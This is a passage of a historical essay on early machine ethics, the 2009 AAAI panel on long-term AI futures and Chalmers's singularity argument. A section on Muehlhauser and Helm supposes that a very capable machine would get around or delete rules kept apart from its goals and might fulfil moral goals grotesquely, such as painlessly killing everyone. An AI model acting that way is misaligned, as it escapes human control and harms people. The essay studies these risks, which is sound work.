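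The most persistent organisers were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. In 2004 they and Chris Armen presented a paper on machine ethics at a workshop of the AAAI conference in San Jose. The following year the Andersons co-chaired an AAAI Fall Symposium on the subject, for which AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers. Their topics included a utilitarian household robot, duty-based machine ethics, the use of web statistics to guide robots and the legal status of a "nonbiological machine". The organisers accepted one paper that openly criticised machine ethics, but rejected Hibbard's paper on regulating superintelligent machines.

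More prominent publications followed. In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers. In 2007 they published an article in *AI Magazine*, where Waldrop had called for a theory of machine ethics twenty years earlier. The magazine had invited the article, according to *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*. Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in 2008, and Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, edited by the Andersons, in 2011.

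This is a respectable record by the signs of recognition set out earlier, though it depended on a few people. The Andersons helped to run the symposium and edited both the special issue and the Cambridge volume. Outsiders also had some say. Allen and colleagues thanked the special issue's anonymous referees, and in 2006 another AAAI conference selected one of the Andersons' programs as an emerging application.

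The group also knew or used little of the earlier work. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), a popular article, includes a timeline that credits the phrase "machine ethics" to J. Storrs Hall in 2000, thirteen years after Waldrop used it. The timeline omits Weld and Etzioni, and Allen and colleagues did not cite them either. A 2009 book on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, so it was not forgotten, but machine ethics did not grow out of it, even though the paper had appeared at the same society's conference.

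### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In the 2006 special issue, the philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College distinguished four kinds of machine by how ethics enters into their behaviour, and the Andersons adopted his classification. Devices that dispense medicine can illustrate the four kinds.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation helps or harms people, such as a pillbox with an alarm, even if its designers never thought about ethics. An implicit ethical agent is one whose designers have built in safe behaviour. A pillbox that locks after the daily dose, for example, prevents an overdose but contains nothing that represents why an overdose is bad. An explicit ethical agent has ethical principles in a form it can apply, for example to decide what to do when a patient refuses a dose. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, can also make and defend ethical judgements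 in general, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that people usually expect of anyone they hold responsible.

Most researchers in machine ethics wanted to build explicit ethical agents. The Andersons preferred them to implicit ones because a machine with principles can cite them to justify its choices and apply them in situations its programmers did not foresee. They saw no need for full ethical agents, because a machine can do the right thing and give an acceptable reason for it without being morally responsible. Allen and colleagues likewise wanted machines that act as if they were moral agents. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind, but the classification let them work together.

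Moor's scheme also reached readers outside computing through his article "Four Kinds of Ethical Robots", which appeared in a Philosophy Now issue on machine morality introduced by *The Conscience Of The Machine*. The boundaries between his categories are not always sharp. Weld and Etzioni's softbot reasons with a written constraint, as an explicit agent would, but the constraint mentions only files and tapes, and the person who wrote it made the ethical judgement behind it.

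### Building ethics in from above or below

Allen told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he and Wallach began *Moral Machines* with the practical question of how to make the kinds of machine people were already building behave better, and so avoided prejudging what morality is. They sorted the possible methods into top-down and bottom-up.

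In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory and write a program that ranks the machine's options by it. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello did this with deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. They wanted a computer to prove that a robot given an ethical code would take only permitted actions and would meet its obligations where these did not conflict. They left the choice of code to others. Thomas Powers proposed that a machine could test its own rules of conduct by Immanuel Kant's method, asking whether everyone could follow them without contradiction. Allen and colleagues saw two general problems with such methods. Ethical theories often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and a program that tried to weigh all of an action's endless consequences would never finish.

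In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires good behaviour through learning or simulated evolution, somewhat as a child does. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that a household robot could search the web for how people describe an act and its results, arguing that imitating millions of people is safer than imitating a few. This assumes that what people write about an act is a good guide to whether it is right. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to new cases, but he concluded that a machine also needs principles to question what its trainers taught it. Allen and colleagues pointed out that there is little reason to expect upbringing to produce moral machines, since it does not reliably produce moral people.

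The categories overlap in practice, and Wallach and Allen also discussed hybrids. The Andersons' program is a hybrid because they took its duties from a theory and had it learn from examples how to settle conflicts between those duties.

### Learning when to accept a refusal

The Andersons started with a simpler program that applied utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. For each person affected by an action, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by its duration and probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a reminder has a 90% chance of mildly annoying a patient for an hour, while saying nothing has a 50% chance of leaving her in severe pain for four hours. The reminder scores −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 and silence scores −2 × 4 × 0.5 = −4, so the program recommends the reminder.

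The Andersons thought a machine might do such sums more carefully and impartially than most people, but they accepted the standard objection that a total of this kind can justify sacrificing one person to benefit others. They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, and the Andersons wanted a program to learn one.

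They chose medicine because medical ethicists agree with one another more than most ethicists do. In the dilemma they studied, a health-care worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who refuses it. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good). A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands her situation, intends the decision and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

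The program takes a score for each duty under each of the two actions. A score of −2 means a serious violation, −1 a lesser one, 0 no effect, +1 minimal satisfaction and +2 the greatest satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other. The invented scores below are for a patient who refuses an antibiotic partly out of an irrational fear.

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
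|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The program searches for a rule that sets minimum values for these differences. Under one such rule, trying again might be preferable when the difference is at least 1 for nonmaleficence and at least −2 for autonomy. The case of the patient in the table meets both conditions. If her refusal were fully autonomous, accepting it might score +2 for autonomy. The difference for autonomy would then fall to −3, and trying again would no longer be preferable under this rule.

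The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces human-readable logical rules, to find the rule. The program starts with the most general rule, that every action is preferable to every other. It then receives examples of correct preferences and the same examples reversed, which are incorrect. Because the starting rule covers both kinds, the program adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers every correct example and no incorrect one.

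With three duties and two actions, the dilemma had only 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, plus the four reversals, and the rule it learned gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The program therefore accepts every fully autonomous refusal, even of a treatment that would save the patient's life.

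The Andersons presented this principle as a discovery because, as far as they knew, nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgements. It also agrees with Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. But the program covered only 18 possible cases, so the test showed only that four examples were enough to fill in the rest. The right answers came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that others in the field agreed with it. People also had to do much of the ethical work before they could enter the scores. In many real cases, the hard part is making judgements such as whether a patient's fear makes her refusal less than fully autonomous. Still, the program showed that a machine can learn an ethical rule from a few examples and state it in a form that ethicists can check.

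### From an adviser to a robot

The Andersons built the principle into two prototypes. One, MedEthEx, advises health-care workers. It asks the worker questions about the case, turns the answers into scores, applies the principle and gives a recommendation with a reason. The worker can ignore the recommendation.

EthEl, the second, acts on its own conclusions and is the source of the care-robot example. A doctor enters the figures for harm, the time of each dose, and how much benefit the patient would lose by missing it and how fast. If the worst harm rates 2 and takes four hours to develop at a steady pace, the harm score rises by half a point every hour. EthEl reminds the patient once the scores make a reminder preferable to silence. If she still refuses, it notifies the doctor once the harm or lost benefit becomes serious enough. Notifying the doctor replaces the original dilemma's option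 of trying again, so the Andersons could reuse the rule without new training.

By 2010 Anderson and Anderson had programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and email the doctor. They believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

The Andersons worded the principle differently in their 2010 article, where the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They dropped the condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. If a well-informed patient calmly declines a medicine that would prevent harm, the robot should now challenge her, whereas under the earlier rule it should accept her decision. The change may only be a simplification for a popular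 magazine, or a result of moving from a bedside conversation to reminders, but it reverses the answer in the cases where autonomy matters most. Readers could spot the difference because the Andersons had written their rule down, which supports their argument for explicit principles.

### Why it was easier to accept than Friendly AI

Machine ethics had small working systems, near-term uses and advocates with university posts, all of which the Singularity Institute lacked. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two philosophers in Athens, Michael Anderson recalled that around 2000 most people regarded the idea of machine ethics as science fiction. He and Susan Anderson therefore deliberately limited their research to immediate, practical concerns, hoping to convince people that it was needed.

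Allen and colleagues were just as careful to avoid prophecy, writing that they were not futurists and that advanced robots would neither enslave nor exterminate anyone. One of their examples was driverless trains, which already ran in several cities and might one day have to choose between two tracks with people on them. Another was a bank computer that blocked Allen's credit card while he was driving from Texas to California. A sceptical engineer could accept that such machines affect people without taking any view of superintelligence.

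The two groups' requests of AI researchers may have mattered more than any of this. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of Friendliness to be ready before anyone built a very capable machine, so a researcher who agreed with him might have to stop work. Allen and colleagues promised that machine ethics would not hinder industry and would let companies use autonomous machines in places otherwise too risky. The Andersons offered it as a more realistic alternative to giving up dangerous technologies, and warned that the public might reject autonomous robots if it suspected them of behaving unethically. Like Weld and Etzioni, they presented safety as a way to keep AI research going.

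This explanation has limits, because the acceptance was only partial. In 2007 the Andersons still considered convincing AI researchers their main challenge within the field. Some critics thought machines too primitive to need ethics, and others asked who would risk the legal liability of using such a system. Most of the advocates also held posts as philosophers or computer scientists, which gave them the security to pursue machine ethics but did not show that any department wanted a specialist in it. Wallach was a lecturer and project coordinator at a bioethics centre at Yale, and Iva Smit, his co-author in 2006, was an independent consultant.

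Weld and Etzioni had university posts, a standard planning method and a problem that any computer user would recognise. Although their paper appeared at AAAI's main conference, later machine ethicists hardly mentioned it. Such advantages seem to have helped authors get published, but they did not ensure that other researchers would build on the work.

Machine ethics had even less effect on how people build AI systems. Its programs relied on written rules, logic and hand-entered scores, while AI research in the 2010s turned to neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. Michael Anderson said in 2021 that he could not see how anyone would guarantee ethical behaviour from such networks, and that deep learning had little to offer machine ethics because there was little data about ethics. His doubt about guarantees remains reasonable, but the lack of data has proved less of an obstacle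 than he expected, since developers now routinely train language models with human ratings and written principles.

Some later work on moral judgement adopted the mainstream methods. In the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen discussed Delphi, a program that gives verdicts on moral situations. Delphi is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Its builders trained it on narrower data than a general language model is trained on, hoping for more appropriate answers. Its method is much closer to Rzepka and Araki's web statistics than to the Andersons' readable rules. AI conferences accepted machine ethics as a topic, but few AI researchers adopted its techniques.

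### No agreed theory and very small domains

Philosophers have not agreed on an ethical theory, so critics asked whose ethics a machine should have. The Andersons replied that a machine works in a limited domain, where ethicists often agree about particular cases even if they disagree about theory. They thought that machines should not make decisions on their own in cases where ethicists disagree. They also thought it was more important for a machine's principles to be consistent than complete, since its designers could add to them as ethicists settled more questions.

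The reply works well for medication reminders but excludes many of the uses that make machine ethics important. Susan Anderson came to agree in the case of driverless cars. Until shortly before the 2021 interview, the Andersons had opposed autonomous machines in life-and-death situations because people disagree about those decisions. She then accepted that driverless cars would probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that letting the public vote on how the cars should act in a crash might make people willing to use them. She considered this consistent with her earlier view because people would still make the decisions in advance. But the medical program was based on agreement among ethicists, which is a different source of authority from a majority vote.

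A second objection is that a program with three duties and 18 cases shows little about real situations. The Andersons called their work a proof of concept and pointed out that their method allows for more duties and finer scores. Adding these is easy, but a robot would also have to recognise which duties a situation involves and how strongly. The Andersons focused on the ethical decision and left aside how a machine would gather this information, which EthEl got from a doctor. Susan Anderson argued that a robot need not first decide whether a situation is ethically significant, because it can apply its principle to everything it does. It would still have to score each duty every time it acts, which is more difficult.

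### What a very powerful machine would do with a moral theory

The Singularity Institute's main reply to machine ethics was *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which appeared in an academic volume that Moor had helped to edit. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to extend machine ethics to machines that could improve themselves beyond human control, whereas Yampolskiy attacked the field as the wrong approach to safety.

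Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. The genie has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. They thought a sufficiently capable machine would resemble this genie, and called such a machine a "superoptimizer" because the word "intelligence" leads people to expect good character as well.

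They then considered what this machine would do under several moral theories. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that endlessly repeat a single blissful experience. If its goal were to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If its goal were to satisfy people's desires, it would have to deal with conflicts within each person and between people. It might instead rewire everyone's brain so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, because that could be easier.

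They thought rules did no better. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, it has a reason to get around them or delete them from its program. Weld and Etzioni's softbot obeys its constraints partly because it cannot rewrite its own planner. If designers make a rule part of the goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human" exactly, and the earlier difficulties return.

Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples, because it might learn an accidental pattern and would soon create situations unlike any in its training. They illustrated this with the story of the neural network and the tanks. In their version the tank photographs were taken on a sunny day, while in Yudkowsky's they were taken on a cloudy one, which strengthens the suspicion that the story is a legend. They had better evidence for their claim that people are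 poor judges of their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the pictures. Few of the men noticed, and those who didn't explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. If people understand their own reasons so poorly, ethicists' intuitions about cases may be a less reliable foundation than the Andersons assumed.

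The argument is persuasive against giving a machine with almost unlimited power any single simple goal. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would fail, and they did not test the Andersons' version of Ross's duties. Several duties that limit one another are harder to satisfy in a grotesque way than a single duty is. They may still not be enough, because a machine free to invent its own options could find one that scores well on every duty but that the designers of the scores would never have accepted. EthEl avoids this danger because it can only remind, wait or call a doctor.

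Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories that start from people's idealised values instead of their present ones, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They conceded that nobody knew whose values to use, how to extract them from human brains, or how far they would converge. Their alternative was much further from a working program than the systems they criticised.

The two sides were mostly discussing different machines, and a designer of care robots in 2012 could reasonably have set the genie scenario aside. But the Andersons did not dismiss the longer-term question. Michael Anderson said in 2021 that nobody yet knew whether superintelligence would become real, but that if it did, people who had given little thought to how such machines should treat them would probably have little say in how they were treated.

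## How established AI researchers answered the long-term worry, 2008–2012

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI. He explained why in John Markoff's New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal, and he thought AI researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later.

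Horvitz chaired the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs, among them Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's driverless car. Oren Etzioni, who had written "The First Law of Robotics" with Weld in 1994, was also a member.

AAAI asked the members to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to fears that people could lose control of them. It referred them to Good's intelligence explosion and to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity". It also asked whether research guidelines, or policies restricting autonomous systems, would be useful, so their remit covered both the engineering and the regulatory forms of the public-safety argument. They worked in three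 subgroups.

| Subgroup | Chair | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control and guidelines | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion, loss of control, rules for autonomous systems |
| Potentially disruptive advances | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, criminal uses of AI |
| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz | Liability, high-stakes decisions in medicine and war, machines that simulate emotion |

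After several months of email and telephone calls, the members met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* gives the dates as 21–22 February 2009 and lists 19 attendees, not including Etzioni. Horvitz and Selman published an interim report that August. Their 2012 reprint still included the note that the final report had not appeared.

### Scepticism, and a case for research

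Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They also reported broad agreement that research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing what it can and cannot do, by proof or by systematic checking.

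Some members went further and recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish the forms it might take, because technical work could show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. They were nearly asking for the kind of study the Singularity Institute said it was doing. The panel's recommendation on verification was more conventional, since its reason applied to any complicated software. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted guarantees about a machine's behaviour because he expected it to become too powerful to correct.

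The members disagreed more than the summary suggests. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, discussed the matter with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow around the time of the newspaper coverage. Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester thought computers would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was easy conversation between people and computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better one. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which McAllester's subgroup assessed.

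Horvitz and Selman did not report how many members shared McAllester's view. In the 2015 slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed AI researchers' disagreements about disruption and loss of control as something the field had to address.

### Why the members were not alarmed

The slow pace of research was one reason established researchers were sceptical of the long-term worry. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the field had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. People who had spent decades trying to make machines recognise objects or understand sentences had little reason to expect a machine to redesign itself soon.

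The source of the warnings also hurt their credibility. Horvitz and Selman associated the hopes with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* was about to become a film, and the fears with popular novels and films about robots. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Selman later recalled that members found the warnings too alarmist and saw no great urgency.

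The members also thought the drama was distracting people from problems researchers could already work on. They wanted AI methods that protect privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and smoother transfers of control between a person and an automatic system. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. As far as they knew, this had not happened, but they recommended working on defences in advance. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out, mainly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives.

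These reasons support different conclusions. Slow progress is good evidence that human-level machines were not imminent in 2009, but weak evidence about what such machines would do once built, which was the subject of Good's argument. Busy scientists gave the alarm little time because novelists and futurists had raised it, but that doesn't make it false. The case for addressing nearer problems was strong, and it would have been just as strong if an intelligence explosion were likely.

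### Reassuring the public

The subgroup on control suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to educate them about the benefits of AI and turn their attention to shorter-term challenges.

This advice fits poorly with the subgroup's other findings. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely its variants were, they could not yet give the public much assurance about it. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort, but they included very little of it in their own report beyond the remarks about slow progress. Readers had to rely mostly on the members' considerable standing, though few of the members had published on the question.

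The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for reflection, but also for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had already halted certain experiments, and the conference produced guidelines that allowed the work to continue. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally clear report for scientists and the public. They saw no further similarity, because the biologists had faced an urgent and fast-moving development during a moratorium, and AI researchers had not.

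Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. His argument for acting early is based on public trust rather than urgency. Reassuring the public would serve that trust only if the reassurance turned out to be right.

In the same article, Horvitz suggested that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory, and Markoff wrote that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that could lead to loss of control. The interim report contains neither idea. The subgroup on law considered who should pay when an autonomous system causes costly and unforeseen harm, but the panel did not propose a new regulator, research guidelines or a pause in research.

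### How others received the report

The chairs first presented the study to other researchers on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a one-hour session with six panellists and two moderators. Tambe and Waltz spoke for two of the subgroups, but McAllester was not on the programme.

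Markoff's article came out ten days later, before the interim report. In it, he made clear that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about crime, jobs and machines that kill without human control. But the headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of the message the panel wanted to send. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. One blogger, by contrast, took from it that the panel was interested only in near-term issues, and was impressed when he later found that AAAI's terms of reference covered much more (*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, 2009).

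Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, observed that nobody from the machine ethics community attended the event, although some attendees had previously commented on AI's social effects. AAAI had hosted a symposium on machine ethics less than four years earlier, so it knew of the field. The panel's subgroup on ethics later recommended engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. The listed members also included nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the panel reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion without any of the idea's main advocates.

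Supporters of Friendly AI seem to have missed the report when it came out. One who found it later complained of finding no published justification for the panel's scepticism. This was a fair criticism of the interim report, which summarised conclusions and left the arguments for a final version.

In 2012 Horvitz and Selman reprinted their report in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the academic volume that also contained Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter on the genie. The editors added comments by two readers. Vinge, whose writings had helped prompt the study, was friendly. He agreed that AI research is only part of a much larger human undertaking and thought better tools for collaboration were the most important way to secure a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He did not mention the panel's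 doubts about an intelligence explosion.

The other commentator, Itamar Arel, was much more critical. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and that one might still come fairly soon. As an example of new ideas from neuroscience, he cited deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It was then a niche method but later became the basis of most progress in AI. Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask how anyone would control them, and he warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

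The volume also included *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that opens with the same warning as Yudkowsky's 2008 Oxford essay. The profession's doubts and the outsiders' argument therefore appeared in one academic book, although it was about the singularity and belonged to a series that was not specifically about AI.

### From Asilomar to Stanford

The panel's most durable result was a century-long study programme at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the questions from Asilomar were too large for a single meeting. He proposed the programme to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. A standing committee with rotating membership would appoint a new study panel every five years to assess how AI was affecting people and society. Four of the seven people on the first committee (Grosz,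 Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Mitchell) had belonged to the AAAI panel.

Horvitz proposed 18 topics. One was safety and autonomy, including how to specify and verify safe behaviour and how a machine might recognise that it doesn't know enough to act. Loss of control now had its own heading, under which he asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would help. Some members of the AAAI panel had recommended similar research in 2009, and Horvitz proposed it for a permanent programme.

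He remained unconvinced, however, and expected that delays in using valuable AI would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people feared, because hospitals and roads would go without tools that could save lives. He wrote that anxieties need an answer even if unwarranted, and worried that fear of losing control could slow or shut down important research. A study could reduce the anxiety by showing that a disaster was infeasible, or show how to make one less likely.

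### Friendly AI in the standard textbook

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in the same year as the panel's interim report. Stuart Russell, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, were not on the panel. Their book discussed Friendly AI, so students could read about Yudkowsky's idea in the field's leading textbook while the field's main scientific society was planning to reassure the public.

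In a short, careful passage, as quoted by Wikipedia, Russell and Norvig attributed to Yudkowsky the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, and they defined it as "a desire not to harm humans". Yudkowsky meant more than this, since a machine that only wanted to avoid harm might do nothing useful. Their definition brings Friendly AI closer to Asimov's First Law, which is more familiar and perhaps easier to include in a textbook.

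Russell and Norvig were explaining a proposal and did not estimate how likely the danger was. But they treated it as a design problem that the field's methods might apply to, whereas the panel's subgroup on control had treated much of the same worry as a matter of public perception. Textbook authors also decide what every student should know, so even a brief mention by authors of this standing was a stronger sign of recognition than an invitation to one of the institute's summits.

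Russell remained interested in the question. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) describes a session he chaired at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, on what would happen if AI succeeded. The speakers included Thrun from the AAAI panel, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the groups missing in 2009. Bryson, who also spoke and had helped to write a set of British principles for robotics, remembered about 45 minutes of intense but cordial discussion.

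### Chalmers restates the argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, took up the subject after the Singularity Institute invited him to its 2009 summit. In *The Singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers (2010) wrote that academics had largely neglected the idea of a singularity, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. He wanted to state the argument precisely enough that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to reject a specific premise.

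He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

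It follows that there will be AI++ within centuries. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He supported the second by arguing that people are likely to build AI by a method they can extend, such as programming or machine learning, so a somewhat better version should follow. The third depends on his proportionality thesis, which in its simplest form is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

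Much depends on this thesis. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains halve each time, starting from 10%, there is no explosion, because the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because Turing also had training, colleagues and earlier mathematics to build on.

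Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one half. An AI researcher could therefore agree with the panel that progress was disappointing and still accept his whole argument. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to continue. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would prevent such research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then get there first.

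He divided safeguards into internal constraints on a machine's values and external constraints on its contact with the world, such as confining it to a simulated environment. In a note on values, he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a much fuller treatment, along with Omohundro's papers and Wallach and Allen's book. A prominent philosopher was thus recommending the institute's long manual and a standard work of machine ethics as contributions to the same problem, at a time when their authors had little contact with one another.

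### Twenty-six replies

The journal's guest editor, Uziel Awret, discussed a symposium with Chalmers at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Awret (2012) reported in *Introduction* that he received enough commentaries for two special issues. There were 26 commentaries, and their authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers.

In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted four commentaries that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity and about eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Another three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. He classified six of the eight AI researchers as favourable, a very different result from the AAAI panel's. But the editor had solicited many of the commentaries, and the eight included Kurzweil, Goertzel and others already known for their interest in the subject. The symposium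 showed that the argument could attract serious academic discussion, but its contributors were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required each improvement to be of a certain minimum size. This reply defends the argument's logic but doesn't settle whether machines could keep making improvements of that size, which was McDermott's real doubt. Selmer Bringsjord, a machine ethics researcher who applied logical methods to robot ethics, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that it wouldn't have to, because mice and Einstein may belong to the same class and still differ enormously in intelligence.

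Chalmers was disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, although by Awret's account the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had suggested that gains in design ability might diminish. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had come closer to the difficulty with a parody of Good's reasoning. If people trained a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at teaching, including at teaching teachers, a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, since a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. Chalmers admitted that the same kind of doubt could apply to AI, and thought that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on this point.

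Some commentators considered the discussion a distraction, much as the AAAI panel had. McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned about people's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that a problem can be important even if others are more important. If there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he thought, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

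## Early proposals to treat advanced AI as a public-safety problem, 2001–2013

The AAAI panel and the Singularity Institute disagreed about the danger, but both expected experts to deal with it. Between 2001 and 2013, a few writers wanted voters, a grant agency or a review board to be involved too. Hibbard made the most political of these proposals, starting four years before the machine ethics symposium that rejected his paper.

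### Machines rewarded for human happiness

Hibbard developed software for displaying scientific data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a century and asked what would make them safe. He rejected fixed rules such as Asimov's laws because every law is ambiguous and needs a judge to apply it, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted designers to work on the machine's motives instead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward for some and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Hibbard reasoned that if the reward depended on people being happy, the machine would learn to make them happy.

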